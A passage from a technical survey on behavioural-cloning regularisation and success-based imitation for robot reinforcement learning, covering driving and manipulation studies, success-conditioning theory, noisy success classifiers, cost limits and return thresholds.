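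MoDem-V2 uses conservative exploration rather than BC regularisation. It restricts the actions the robot carries out while collecting data, and gradually relaxes this restriction as real experience improves the model. Its training objective has no penalty for departing from the cloned policy during practice. A frozen model doesn't improve during training, so there is no comparable reason to phase out a BC term.

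The danger also comes at a different time. MoDem-V2 prevents faults during practice, whereas a policy trained inside a learned model moves the arm only after training, when it may already have drifted far from the demonstrations. The policy's first real episode resembles MoDem's first planned episodes, in which the robot relied on a model trained on little beyond demonstrated behaviour. MoDem-V2 therefore supports the reasoning behind BC regularisation, that actions near the demonstrations are less violent while the model is unreliable, but it does not test the regularisation term.

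*SLowRL* (2026) restricts a pretrained walking policy in another way, by fine-tuning it with low-rank updates, which can change the network's weights in only a few independent directions. Training a trot with unrestricted updates caused an average of 14.25 falls, collisions or joint-limit violations per run, or 7.5 with added safety mechanisms. The restricted version had none in four runs. But the starting policy was deliberately fragile, which probably made the difference larger than usual.

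### Collision counts from driving

*CoIRL-AD* (2025) is the closest to the missing experiment, but it uses a car instead of a robot arm. It trains a driving policy in a latent world model and compares several ways of combining imitation with reinforcement learning. The figures below are averages for paths planned one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Training method | Distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
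|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.66 m | 0.22% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 6.55 m | 4.93% |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 4.22 m | 4.32% |
| Both losses added together | 0.76 m | 0.23% |

In *CoIRL-AD*, adding an imitation loss to reinforcement learning cut the collision rate to about a twentieth. Using imitation only as a starting point helped very little, which is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' result at α = 0. *CoIRL-AD* attributes the poor results without the loss to a world model that was trained only on expert driving and could predict overly good outcomes for other actions.

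The comparison has two weaknesses. The policy trained without imitation planned paths that were 6.55 m off on average, so it may have failed to learn to drive rather than exploited errors in the model. The collisions are also overlaps between planned paths and recorded traffic, not crashes during driving. The combined policy collided about as often as the one trained only by imitation, so the imitation loss preserved that policy's level of safety but did not improve on it.

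Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, made a better-controlled comparison, but in a hand-built simulator. Their policy practised driving among copies of itself for 20 billion steps. It earned one point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained two versions with the same settings, except that one also had a forward KL penalty, with a weight of 0.075, towards a frozen policy cloned from human driving. They tested both in 10,000 new scenarios in which all other road users repeated recorded movements.

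| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that the policy caused | 213 | 62 |
| Average change in speed at impact | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Largest change in speed at impact | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Share of collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The number of severe collisions fell from about 50 to one. The reward does not explain this fall, because it deducts the same point for a scrape as for a high-speed crash. The preference against severe collisions came from the human driving data, which also counteracted the discount factor's incentive to hurry. Episodes lasted 38 steps on average without the penalty and 64 with it.

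This is the best available evidence that a behavioural cloning term can compensate for an incomplete reward. It provides no evidence about model exploitation, because the policy was trained and tested in the same simulator.

Some measures got worse. The share of scenarios in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on how much human data went into the clone. With only ten minutes of data, the policy caused fewer collisions, but its total collision rate, which includes collisions caused by other vehicles, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. A study that counted only one kind of unsafe event could have missed these changes.

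### When the demonstrations are unsafe

A BC term can pass on an expert's careless habits as well as careful ones. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates damage in simulated households. Every object starts with 100 health points and loses them when force, temperature or contact with liquid exceeds a limit. The user has to set these limits by hand, and they are approximate. A laptop, for example, tolerates 20 simulated drops of water and loses five points per time step for each drop beyond that. An episode counts as safe only if the robot completes the task and every object stays above 95 points.

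In one task, the robot had to move a cup of water without spilling it on electrical equipment. Balaji and colleagues cloned a policy from 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It completed the task in every test but did so safely in only 20%, even though half of the demonstrations were safe. This may be because the policy outputs an average action plus Gaussian noise, and an average of safe and unsafe paths can be unsafe. A BC term that used this policy as its reference would pull the trained policy towards spilling.

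Balaji and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with an explicit penalty for damage, and its rate of safe success rose to 100%. On a different task, shelving a cereal box among fragile objects, they froze the cloned policy and trained only a network that chose its starting noise, as *Dream to Remember* does. The rate of safe success rose from 13% to 33%. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a method that can only choose among an unsafe policy's actions has less room to improve safety.

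They also used a real Franka arm to test how much the choice of demonstrations matters. They trained one policy on demonstrations by people who saw only the ordinary video feed, and the other on a larger set, after removing every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy attempted the cereal-box task and a water-pouring task ten times.

| Outcome in 20 real attempts | Ordinary demonstrations | Damaging episodes removed |
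|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 14 | 15 |
| Task completed safely | 1 | 13 |
| Unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a bottle or wetting a laptop | 15 | 3 |

Both policies imitated their data in the same way and completed the tasks about equally often, so the difference in safety came mainly from the data. The size of that difference is only a rough estimate because it is based on 20 attempts. The result also shows that ordinary teleoperation can produce unsafe demonstrations, because operators may not notice the damage they cause.

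### When the robot leaves the demonstrated states

A policy cloned from safe demonstrations can still be unsafe. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) trained OCTO, a general-purpose robot policy, to imitate safe demonstrations of air hockey. On the physical robot, the policy still violated the safety constraints heavily, and the violations increased as training continued. Poor imitation alone doesn't easily explain the increase, since more training should normally improve imitation. A policy that has learned to strike quickly may have less room for error when it drifts from the demonstrated motion.

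Such a clone would be an unreliable reference policy outside the demonstrated states. Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, avoided this problem by using a conventional navigation planner as the reference. They trained a wheeled robot to move through a simulated hospital and penalised the squared difference between its commands and the planner's. The planner calculates each command from the robot's current surroundings, so it can respond to situations that no demonstration contains. Even so, they added a supervisor that switches to a slow, simple controller when an obstacle comes too close, because learned policies can fail unexpectedly on particular inputs. This approach suits navigation better than drawer closing, since a planner that avoids obstacles is easier to write than one that pushes objects safely.

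In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, regularisation also gave less protection in difficult situations. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the regularised policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases, three to four times their usual rate, but they were still safer than the unregularised policy. Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable, because recorded vehicles cut in front of the car and could not react to it.

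### When the weight is too small

Starting from a clone without a BC term is the same as setting α to zero. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, studied a robot that plays Klask, a table-top game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. Their simulator includes a network trained to reproduce the behaviour of the robot's motors, using data that cover commanded speeds up to 0.2 m/s.

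Sohm and colleagues trained a policy with PPO from a cloned starting point, with no BC term during practice. They allowed commands up to 1.0 m/s, and the policy commanded speeds up to five times the range in the motor data, so the network's predictions at those speeds were extrapolations. They never ran this policy on the robot, so whether it would have caused damage is unknown.

In simulation, the cloned start reduced one kind of failure, in which the robot moved its own peg into its goal. When the reward depended only on goals, this happened in 34% of episodes with a random start and 13% with a cloned one, but results varied so much across five training runs that the difference was not statistically clear. With a dense reward that also penalised this mistake directly, the rates were 5% and 7%, and the cloned start had no detectable benefit. In this game, demonstrations seemed to help most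 when the reward did not directly penalise the mistake.

An engineer who chooses the BC weight α by success rate, as Chandra and colleagues and *Dream to Remember* did, may set it too low for safety. In the earlier example with three pushes, the policy could succeed equally often at two weights but slam the drawer far more often at the smaller one. Counting force violations as well would give the engineer a reason to choose the larger weight. How quickly unsafe events fall as α rises is an open question. Cornelisse and colleagues compared collision counts only at one nonzero weight and at zero.

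### When the expert and the robot have different limits

An action that is safe for the expert can be unsafe for a robot that perceives less. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, call this difference in perception the "imitation gap". In their example, a car learns to drive in fog by copying a car that drove in clear weather. It copies the speed but cannot see far enough ahead to drive safely at that speed. The demonstrations never show the slower, more cautious driving it needs.

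They tested this in a driving simulator based on recorded human trips. Some policies could see only a few metres, and others received noisy positions or missed some vehicles. For each type of perception, they compared pure behavioural cloning with cloning combined with reinforcement learning. The reward deducted a point for each time step the car overlapped another vehicle or was off the road. The cloning loss had a weight of 1 and the reinforcement learning loss a weight of 0.05.

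The combined policies were safer overall, but they reduced collisions only slightly. With full access to the recorded scene, the car collided in 21.2% of scenarios, down from 22.2%, and left the road in 6.7%, down from 7.8%. With a view of only four metres in every direction, the off-road share fell from 7.2% to 4.3%, but collisions stayed at about 24%. The combined policies sometimes braked hard when something came into view, whereas the human drivers had usually seen it earlier and braked smoothly.

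Hard braking was thus a safe departure from the demonstrations, and a strong BC term would have discouraged it. Such a term could also discourage safe behaviour in the drawer task. A person steering the arm can usually see the handle, but the gripper may hide it from the policy's cameras. The safest response might then be to slow down, even if the expert never did. Reinforcement learning can discover this response only if the reward penalises collisions, as it did in *IGDrivSim*. Chandra and colleagues' success classifier does not penalise them.

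The expert's physical limits can also differ from the robot's. Sohm and colleagues cloned one policy from people playing Klask, and about 4% of its commands exceeded the 0.2 m/s range of the motor data, reaching up to 0.33 m/s. Staying close to the human players would not have kept every command within that range. Sohm and colleagues capped commands at 0.2 m/s when they ran a different cloned policy on the real robot.

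## Regularising toward episodes that succeeded

A BC term with a fixed target discourages every departure from the demonstrations, including a firm push that would close the drawer more often. Success-based regularisation pulls the policy towards successful episodes, whether the expert or the policy produced them, so the target can change during training.

One round has four steps:

1. The policy attempts the task many times, on the robot or in imagined rollouts.
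2. A person, a simulator or a success classifier labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The algorithm adds the successes to the expert demonstrations, forming a dataset $\mathcal D^+$, and discards the failures.
4. Training applies the BC loss to this dataset, either alone or alongside the predicted return:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,p_\phi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r_t\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

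*Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) proposed training an agent to reproduce its own past good experiences, and found this especially helpful on tasks that are hard to explore. The original method uses no success label. Apart from a term that encourages variety, its policy loss, which *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) restates, is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\max(R-V(s),\,0)\big],$$

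where R is the return that followed the action and V(s) is the return the agent expected. If the only reward is one point for a closed drawer, failed attempts have a weight of zero. Ignoring the discount, a success has a weight of 0.4 where the agent expected to succeed 60% of the time, and 0.05 where it expected to succeed 95% of the time. *Match or Replay* (2026) combines self-imitation with PPO and reports better exploration and stability under both sparse and dense rewards.

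### What imitating success yields

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the episodes, and let Q(s, a) be the probability that an episode succeeds after action a in state s. The probability of choosing a and then succeeding is $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$. Dividing by the overall probability of success from that state, V(s), gives the share of each action among the successes:

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\sum_b \pi_0(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b).$$

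A policy that fits the successful episodes perfectly chooses actions with these probabilities. In the earlier example, suppose the gentle push, firm push and slam succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. One round of fitting lowers the probability of choosing the gentle push from 90% to 88.5%, and raises that of the firm push from 9.9% to 11.4% and that of the slam from 0.1% to 0.16%. The overall success rate rises from 61.0% to 61.2%.

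One round can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V, which is 1.64 here. The limit is looser when success is rare. If a policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, one round can make an action that always leads to success 20 times as likely.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that this update exactly solves a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max_\pi L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\sum_s d^+(s)\,I(s).$$

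L(π) estimates the gain in success rate from choosing actions with π in the states that $\pi_0$ visits. The weight $d^+(s)$ is how often successful episodes visit state s. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{\pi_0(a)},$$

and I(s), the "action-influence", is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions divided by V². The data therefore determine how far the policy may move, and the engineer has no α to choose.

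The chi-squared divergence penalises a shift towards rare actions more heavily than KL divergence does. With a limit of 0.1 on the divergence, the slam's share could rise from 0.1% to 3.7% under reverse KL, but only to 1.1% under chi-squared.

Russo also proved that three quantities are equal in every state: the relative gain from the new action choices, the chi-squared distance between the old and new policies, and the action-influence. In the drawer example, all three are 0.0028. An engineer can therefore estimate how much a round achieved by measuring that distance, without running new trials.

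If all actions succeed about equally often, imitating the successes barely changes the policy. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a one-step choice between two options. One succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the old policy chooses each half the time. Imitating the successes changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, or 1% of the available improvement.

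According to Russo, exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, and when it fails, it fails by changing too little. "Exact" is an important condition. A real policy network fits a limited number of episodes imperfectly, and its success rate can differ from the ideal one by up to

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2},$$

where Δ is the extra imitation loss over an episode. M is the largest ratio between how often successful episodes visit a state and how often the ideal policy does. It equals 1 when every action has a single definite outcome. It is larger when some successes depended on luck, such as a drawer that happened not to stick, because imitation reproduces the action but not the luck. Even with M = 1, an extra loss of 0.02 allows an error of 10 percentage points, far more than the 0.2 points gained in the drawer example.

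### Repeating the update

Small changes add up over many rounds. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the policy after k rounds. For a single choice with fixed success probabilities, it is

$$\pi_k(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^k}{\sum_b\pi_0(b)\,Q(b)^k}.$$

| Rounds | Gentle push | Firm push | Slam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
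| 1 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 19.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 30.3% | 10.8% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 89.9% |

The formula matches the reverse KL solution with log Q as the value and α = 1/k as the weight. Each additional round therefore weakens the regularisation, just as lowering α would.

Brun and Sun proved that, under mild conditions, the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy already takes. For a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of that policy's value grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). That number can still be large; in Russo's bandit, the better option takes 110 rounds to reach a 90% share.

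For longer tasks with a discount factor γ, Brun and Sun's bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^p$. Chandra and colleagues use γ = 0.999, which makes p more than 16,000, so the bound is of no practical use there. Brun and Sun note that convergence may be faster on typical problems, and that slow change keeps learning stable.

Restricting a policy to its existing actions offers limited protection on a robot. A Gaussian policy gives every action some probability, so the restriction formally excludes nothing. The sample size matters more in practice, because the policy can only imitate successes that were recorded, and a slam with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 attempts.

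### Sparse rewards and departures from the demonstrations

The method suits sparse rewards because it needs only the outcome of each episode. Once an episode is labelled a success, every action in it becomes a training example, including the first movement towards the drawer, long before any reward. When the BC loss is the whole objective, training needs no value function, so it avoids the errors caused by bootstrapping on truncated rollouts.

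Repeated success conditioning also lets the policy improve on the expert. With a frozen reference policy and α = 0.5, the firm push settles at 11.8%. With repeated conditioning, it reaches 30% after ten rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's result.

This freedom makes the term a weaker safeguard. Russo showed that imitating successes sampled from the current policy updates it in the same direction as ordinary policy-gradient learning on the success rate. Adding these fresh successes therefore strengthens the policy's existing incentive instead of restraining it. Any restraint must come from the expert's episodes and older successes. If $\mathcal D^+$ contains 50 demonstrations and 950 of the policy's own successes, a random batch is on average 5% expert data. Fixing the expert's share of each batch would preserve more of the original restraint.

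### Violent successes

A success label doesn't record force, so imitating successful episodes leaves the share of hard pushes unchanged if they succeed as often as gentle ones. If hard pushes succeed slightly more often, their share grows every round. Suppose they initially make up 5% of attempts and succeed 95% of the time, while gentle pushes succeed 90% of the time. Hard pushes then make up 13% of attempts after 20 rounds, 44% after 50 and 92% after 100. The success rate rises throughout, as Russo's theorem guarantees.

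This growth follows from the update rule and is not an experimental finding. But the episodes that would cause it are common. Many of the successful episodes in Fan and colleagues' tests broke a safety limit, and a filter that checks only for success would keep all of them.

### False positives in the retained data

When a classifier supplies the labels, training imitates the episodes that the classifier accepts. If it accepts true successes with probability t and failures with probability f, the update replaces Q(a) with

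$$f+(t-f)\,Q(a).$$

If f is the same for every action and smaller than t, better actions still gain probability, but more slowly. Imitation can favour a worse action when the classifier mistakes its failures for successes. Suppose one push closes the drawer half the time, and the classifier accepts all of its successes and half of its failures, for a total acceptance rate of 75%. Another push succeeds 70% of the time, and the classifier accepts only its successes, for a total of 70%. Imitation then increases the worse push's share every round.

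Simpler checks can be much less precise than Chandra and colleagues' classifier. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) simulated two-armed robots that passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed, and judged success only from the robot's joint readings. Of 500 episodes that passed this check on each task, 47.6% of the cube episodes and 31.8% of the peg episodes had actually failed. Because the failures were deliberately induced and the check was loose, these rates don't estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary datasets.

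Bedi then trained detectors to find the false successes. A detector that used the final camera image caught 99% of them for the cube and 94% for the peg. One that used joint velocities caught 97% and 65%, but relied on differences so small that noise in real sensors would probably hide them.

As the policy improves, a classifier can also become less reliable on the failures that remain. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray by repeatedly refitting its controller to attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, classified the same attempts without influencing training. Many of the failures were "hovers", in which the gripper held the cube over the tray without releasing it.

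| Average over 20 runs | Untrained controller | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that were hovers wrongly accepted as successes | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |

Training reduced the number of false successes, but the judge accepted a larger share of the remaining hovers. More of these were below the tray's rim, which could hide the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. The judge had made no false acceptances from the same camera on an earlier set of test images, but that set contained no low hovers. Refitting the controller to all attempts, successful or not, also raised the acceptance rate for hovers to 41.4%, so selecting successes explains only part of the change. An engineer who relies on such a judge would need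 to recheck it on the latest policy's failures.

In a learned model, even a filter with a perfect classifier would keep the hallucinated successes that Yin and colleagues described.

### Weighting successes differently

A hard filter treats all the actions in a successful episode alike, including fumbles that the robot later corrected. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, give each action its own weight. Their method, HABC, trains one network output to predict the probability of success, $p_v$, and another to predict the number of steps left until success. From these it computes $A_v$, the change in the predicted chance of success on a log-odds scale, and $A_e$, which is positive when the robot progresses faster than expected. The weight is

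$$g=1+\tanh\big((1-p_v)A_v+p_v A_e\big).$$

When success is uncertain, the weight depends mostly on whether the action made success more likely, but once success is likely, it depends mostly on speed. Failed episodes still have a weight of zero. If a person took over during an episode, only the policy's actions after the last takeover receive the outcome label, so the mistakes that led to the takeover don't count as part of a success.

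Fang and colleagues used HABC to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on a real two-armed robot. Success at filling and closing a pencil pouch rose from 36% after training on demonstrations to 60% after the first phase of practice, and the best later version reached 92%. The corresponding figures were 44%, 78% and 88% for putting a bottle in a paper bag, and 12%, 22% and 38% for packing a snack bag. HABC also outperformed a hard filter on individual actions, but the filter lacked the rule about human takeovers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft weights.

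HABC could make the violence problem worse, because a slam gets more weight if it closes the drawer sooner. At $p_v$ = 0.95 and $A_v$ = 0, an action with an $A_e$ of 0.5 has a weight of 1.44, compared with 0.56 for an action with an $A_e$ of −0.5. Fang and colleagues measured success and episode length, but not force.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of successful demonstrations that could easily have gone wrong. Its world model generates video from random noise, so the same actions can have different outcomes depending on the noise. StressDream adjusts the noise to make a described event, such as "the coffee beans spill", more likely. A vision-language model scores whether the event occurs, and a second term keeps the noise close to what the world model saw in training. A successful demonstration keeps a weight of 1.0 if it still succeeds with the adjusted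 noise, and its weight drops to 0.1 if it fails.

Steering raised the share of real failures the model could reproduce from 54% to 94%. It also produced few false alarms in a simple simulated car with known dynamics. When Seo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 successful demonstrations per task with these weights, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

This method can address some unsafe behaviour directly, because the description can name a spill or a collision. But the event must be visible on camera, and the world model's training data must include similar events. A driving model trained without collisions could not generate them even with steering. In the drawer example, StressDream might detect a cabinet that visibly shakes, but not a hard impact that leaves everything in place.

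### Matching the states that successes visit

A BC term tells the policy what to do in states from successful episodes, but not how to return to those states after leaving them. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, turn the successes into a reward instead:

$$r(s,a)=r_{\mathrm{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right).$$

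Here $r_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the sparse reward for success, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ are how often successful and failed episodes visit a state and action. A classifier trained to tell successful from failed episodes estimates the ratio $w^+/w^-$. The extra reward is clipped to between −β and β, then scaled by λ. The policy gains reward for reaching states and actions typical of successful episodes and loses reward for reaching those typical of failed ones.

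On seven simulated kitchen tasks, this reward worked significantly better than a BC term on successful episodes. Both versions trained a network to choose a frozen policy's starting noise, as *Dream to Remember* does. On a real robot arm, this reward raised success above 80% on three tasks, including two where the sparse reward alone had produced no improvement.

Tsao and colleagues proved that if actions have fixed outcomes, any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the original one. This helps with learning but gives no protection against force, because the extra reward encourages hard pushes if they are more common in successful episodes than in failed ones.

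### Adding a cost limit to the label

The most direct remedy is to change what counts as a good episode. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) classes an episode as good if its return reaches a threshold and its total cost stays within a limit, and as bad otherwise. For the drawer, the cost could be the number of time steps with a force above 200 N, with a limit of zero. The update would then multiply each action's probability by the chance that it leads to a success within the limit. The probability of a slam that always exceeded 200 N would fall to zero after one round, however reliably it closed the drawer.

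Hoang and colleagues' method, SIM, trains a network to distinguish bad episodes from good and recent ones, and rewards the policy for moving away from the bad ones. They tested it on six simulated tasks, such as reaching goals and pressing buttons, with average cost limited to 18. SIM achieved more reward than the other methods that kept to the limit. It also works without a known cost function if someone can identify which episodes broke the rules, which a person could do for slams by listening.

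Hoang and colleagues tried plain behavioural cloning on the good episodes in two environments. In both, the policy earned the highest reward but exceeded the cost limit, even though every episode it imitated had stayed within that limit. Small imitation errors may have led the policy into states where it incurred more cost. Filtering can still help considerably, as it did when Balaji and colleagues removed damaging demonstrations.

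A combined label also treats harmless and harmful failures alike. Suppose one push closes the drawer safely 50% of the time and otherwise stops short. Another closes it safely 60% of the time and otherwise exceeds the force limit. Imitating the safe successes favours the second push because it succeeds safely more often, so a policy that starts by using both equally would move from 20% violations towards 40%. Preventing this requires a separate penalty for violations, because removing them from the training data is not enough.

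The label is also harder to apply to imagined episodes, because a camera-based world model doesn't predict force, whereas real demonstrations and test runs can include force or torque readings. Hoang and colleagues add that SIM won't work if the starting policy rarely produces episodes within the cost limit. For example, a robot that slams the drawer on almost every attempt would first need gentle demonstrations to imitate.

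## Why success-based regularisation fits graded rewards poorly

Closing a drawer either succeeds or fails, but performance on many robot tasks is a matter of degree. A walking robot covers more or less ground, a car drives more or less smoothly, and an arm holds its position with more or less error. Every episode earns a return, and no particular return separates success from failure. A method that depends on success labels therefore needs someone to choose a threshold return, and that choice affects what the policy learns.

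### Where a success label enters a method

A classifier trained on labelled frames can supply the reward when a task has an end state. Chandra and colleagues' classifier learned from frames that showed a closed drawer, but no frame can show that walking is complete. *WoVR* describes a more graded reward, in which a vision-language model looks at four consecutive imagined frames and picks one of 11 levels of progress. This gives more feedback than a yes or no, but it still requires an end point. For walking, the designer has to reward a measured quantity such as speed, which the learned model has to predict. A classifier's reward also cannot exceed 1 per step, whereas a predicted speed may have no upper limit. A single model error can therefore add more reward, and the engineer needs a larger α to outweigh it.

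Success labels can also determine which episodes to imitate. Without them, the usual substitute is a threshold on return, either a fixed number or a share such as the best 20%. Filtering by true success discards a smaller share of episodes as the policy improves. When 90% of attempts succeed, one round of imitating the successes can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Keeping the best 20% allows a factor of up to 5 in every round, so selection for higher returns stays just as strong however good the policy already is.

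Finally, success labels can set the schedule for the BC weight α. An engineer may want a high weight while the policy is poor and a lower one later. If p is the success rate on the robot, a simple rule is α = α₀(1 − p), which leaves 40% of the initial weight at 60% success and 5% at 95%. A walking speed of 1.4 m/s doesn't show how much the policy has left to learn. The engineer could instead lower α once the policy's return exceeds the expert's, but would have to measure both returns on the robot. In the learned model, exploitation raises the return and the success rate alike, so a schedule based on either would weaken the safeguard just when it was needed.

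A fixed setting also has drawbacks. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained the simulated HalfCheetah robot on recordings and then let it practise. BEAR, which limits the policy's distance from the data, improved very slowly during practice, while a version with a looser limit got worse at first. *AWAC* attributes the slow improvement to BEAR's estimate of the behaviour policy, which fitted poorly as new data arrived. A frozen reference policy avoids this fitting problem.

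### Ten walking episodes

Suppose a legged robot walks in ten-second episodes, and its return is the distance it covers in metres. The ten episodes below are invented. Impact is the force of the hardest footfall in the episode, as a multiple of the robot's weight, and anything above 2.5 risks damaging the joints.

| Episode | Return (m) | Impact (× weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.4 |
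| 3 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 17 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 19 | 3.1 |

Keeping the top 20% leaves episodes 9 and 10. The average return rises from 12.8 m to 18 m, and the share of episodes above the impact limit rises from 20% to 100%. A lower threshold of 12 m would keep six episodes, two of which are above the limit. More accurate predictions would not help, because the return does not include impact.

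When the policy imitates successful drawer episodes, hard pushes become more common only if they succeed more often than gentle ones. In walking, speed and impact tend to rise together for physical reasons, so selecting for high return also selects for high impact. A cost limit like Hoang and colleagues' would remove episodes 9 and 10 before the ranking. The two best remaining episodes would then be 7 and 8, which are the closest to the limit, so a policy that imitated them could exceed it through a small error.

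### Luck and easy starting states

A high return can also come from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling task that has three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, and the recorded policy chose each action a third of the time. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble that happened to pay off but loses 2.5 on average. A policy cloned from those episodes therefore earns

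$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx -0.17.$$

Selecting episodes by return favours lucky ones, and more data would not help, because the selection removes the episodes in which the same risky behaviour failed. Most offline benchmarks hide this problem because their dynamics are nearly deterministic. Real robots are less predictable because they make contact with their surroundings, so a fast walk may have earned its high return because a foot happened not to slip.

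Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups episodes so that membership of a group is independent of chance events, then labels each episode with its group's average return. ESPER earned the full 1.0 on the gambling task, while a policy conditioned on individual returns earned −0.02. The grouping requires additional networks that must separate the robot's choices from chance.

With a true success label, luck is less harmful. As Russo proved, exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate. A return threshold has no such guarantee, because it replaces the real objective with a proxy. Russo compares it with a "faithful" label, which marks each episode as a success with probability equal to its return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The one-step gain in return from the threshold, divided by the gain from the faithful label, is

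$$\sqrt{\tilde I/I}\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}(A,\tilde A).$$

The action-influences $I$ and $\tilde I$ measure how much the chance of success varies between actions under the faithful label and the threshold, respectively. The correlation compares how much better than average each action is under the two criteria. A threshold can speed up learning by separating actions more sharply, but it does harm if it ranks them wrongly.

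Russo's example has 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably gives about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. If those 99 all have the middle shape in Russo's range, the average reward starts at 0.504, and one round with the faithful label raises it to 0.507. Using a threshold of 0.8 instead raises it to 0.512, because the reliable option usually passes and the others usually do not. A threshold of 0.99 lowers it to 0.501, because the volatile options pass more often than the reliable one. An engineer who sets a demanding threshold to select only the best behaviour may therefore end up selecting the most erratic behaviour.

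Starting conditions distort the ranking in a similar way. Suppose a robot averages 16 m on downhill starts and 10 m on uphill ones. A clumsy downhill walk of 15 m then outranks an excellent uphill walk of 13 m. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) corrects for this by subtracting the expected return from the starting state, $\hat V(s_0)$, before weighting episodes:

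$$w_i\propto\exp\!\big((G_i-\hat V(s_{i,0}))/\beta\big).$$

The downhill walk now scores −1 and the uphill walk +3. The correction depends on how well $\hat V$ predicts the return from each start, and it does not correct for luck later in the episode.

### Weighting by return instead of selecting

An engineer can avoid a threshold by keeping every episode and giving better ones more weight. The gentlest such rule follows from Russo's faithful label and, on average, multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, the action's expected return divided by the policy's average. Brun and Sun study the same update for dense rewards and prove that it never lowers the expected return from any state. They note that the new policy can no longer be interpreted as the old one conditioned on success.

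The update requires non-negative returns, and adding a constant to every return changes it. In the walking example, the two episodes above the impact limit receive 28% of the weight. If the robot also earned 100 points per episode for staying upright, those two episodes would receive 21%, barely more than their 20% share of the data, and learning would be much slower.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, use exponential weights. Their method, AWR, trains the policy to maximise

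$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big((R-V(s))/\beta\big)\Big],$$

where R is the return that followed the action and V(s) is the average return from that state. This is behavioural cloning with a weight on each example. It approximates the policy with the highest estimated return within a fixed KL distance of the recorded behaviour, so β plays the part of α. A large β imitates everything almost equally, and a small β imitates mainly the best episodes.

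The shares below treat the ten walks as starting from the same state.

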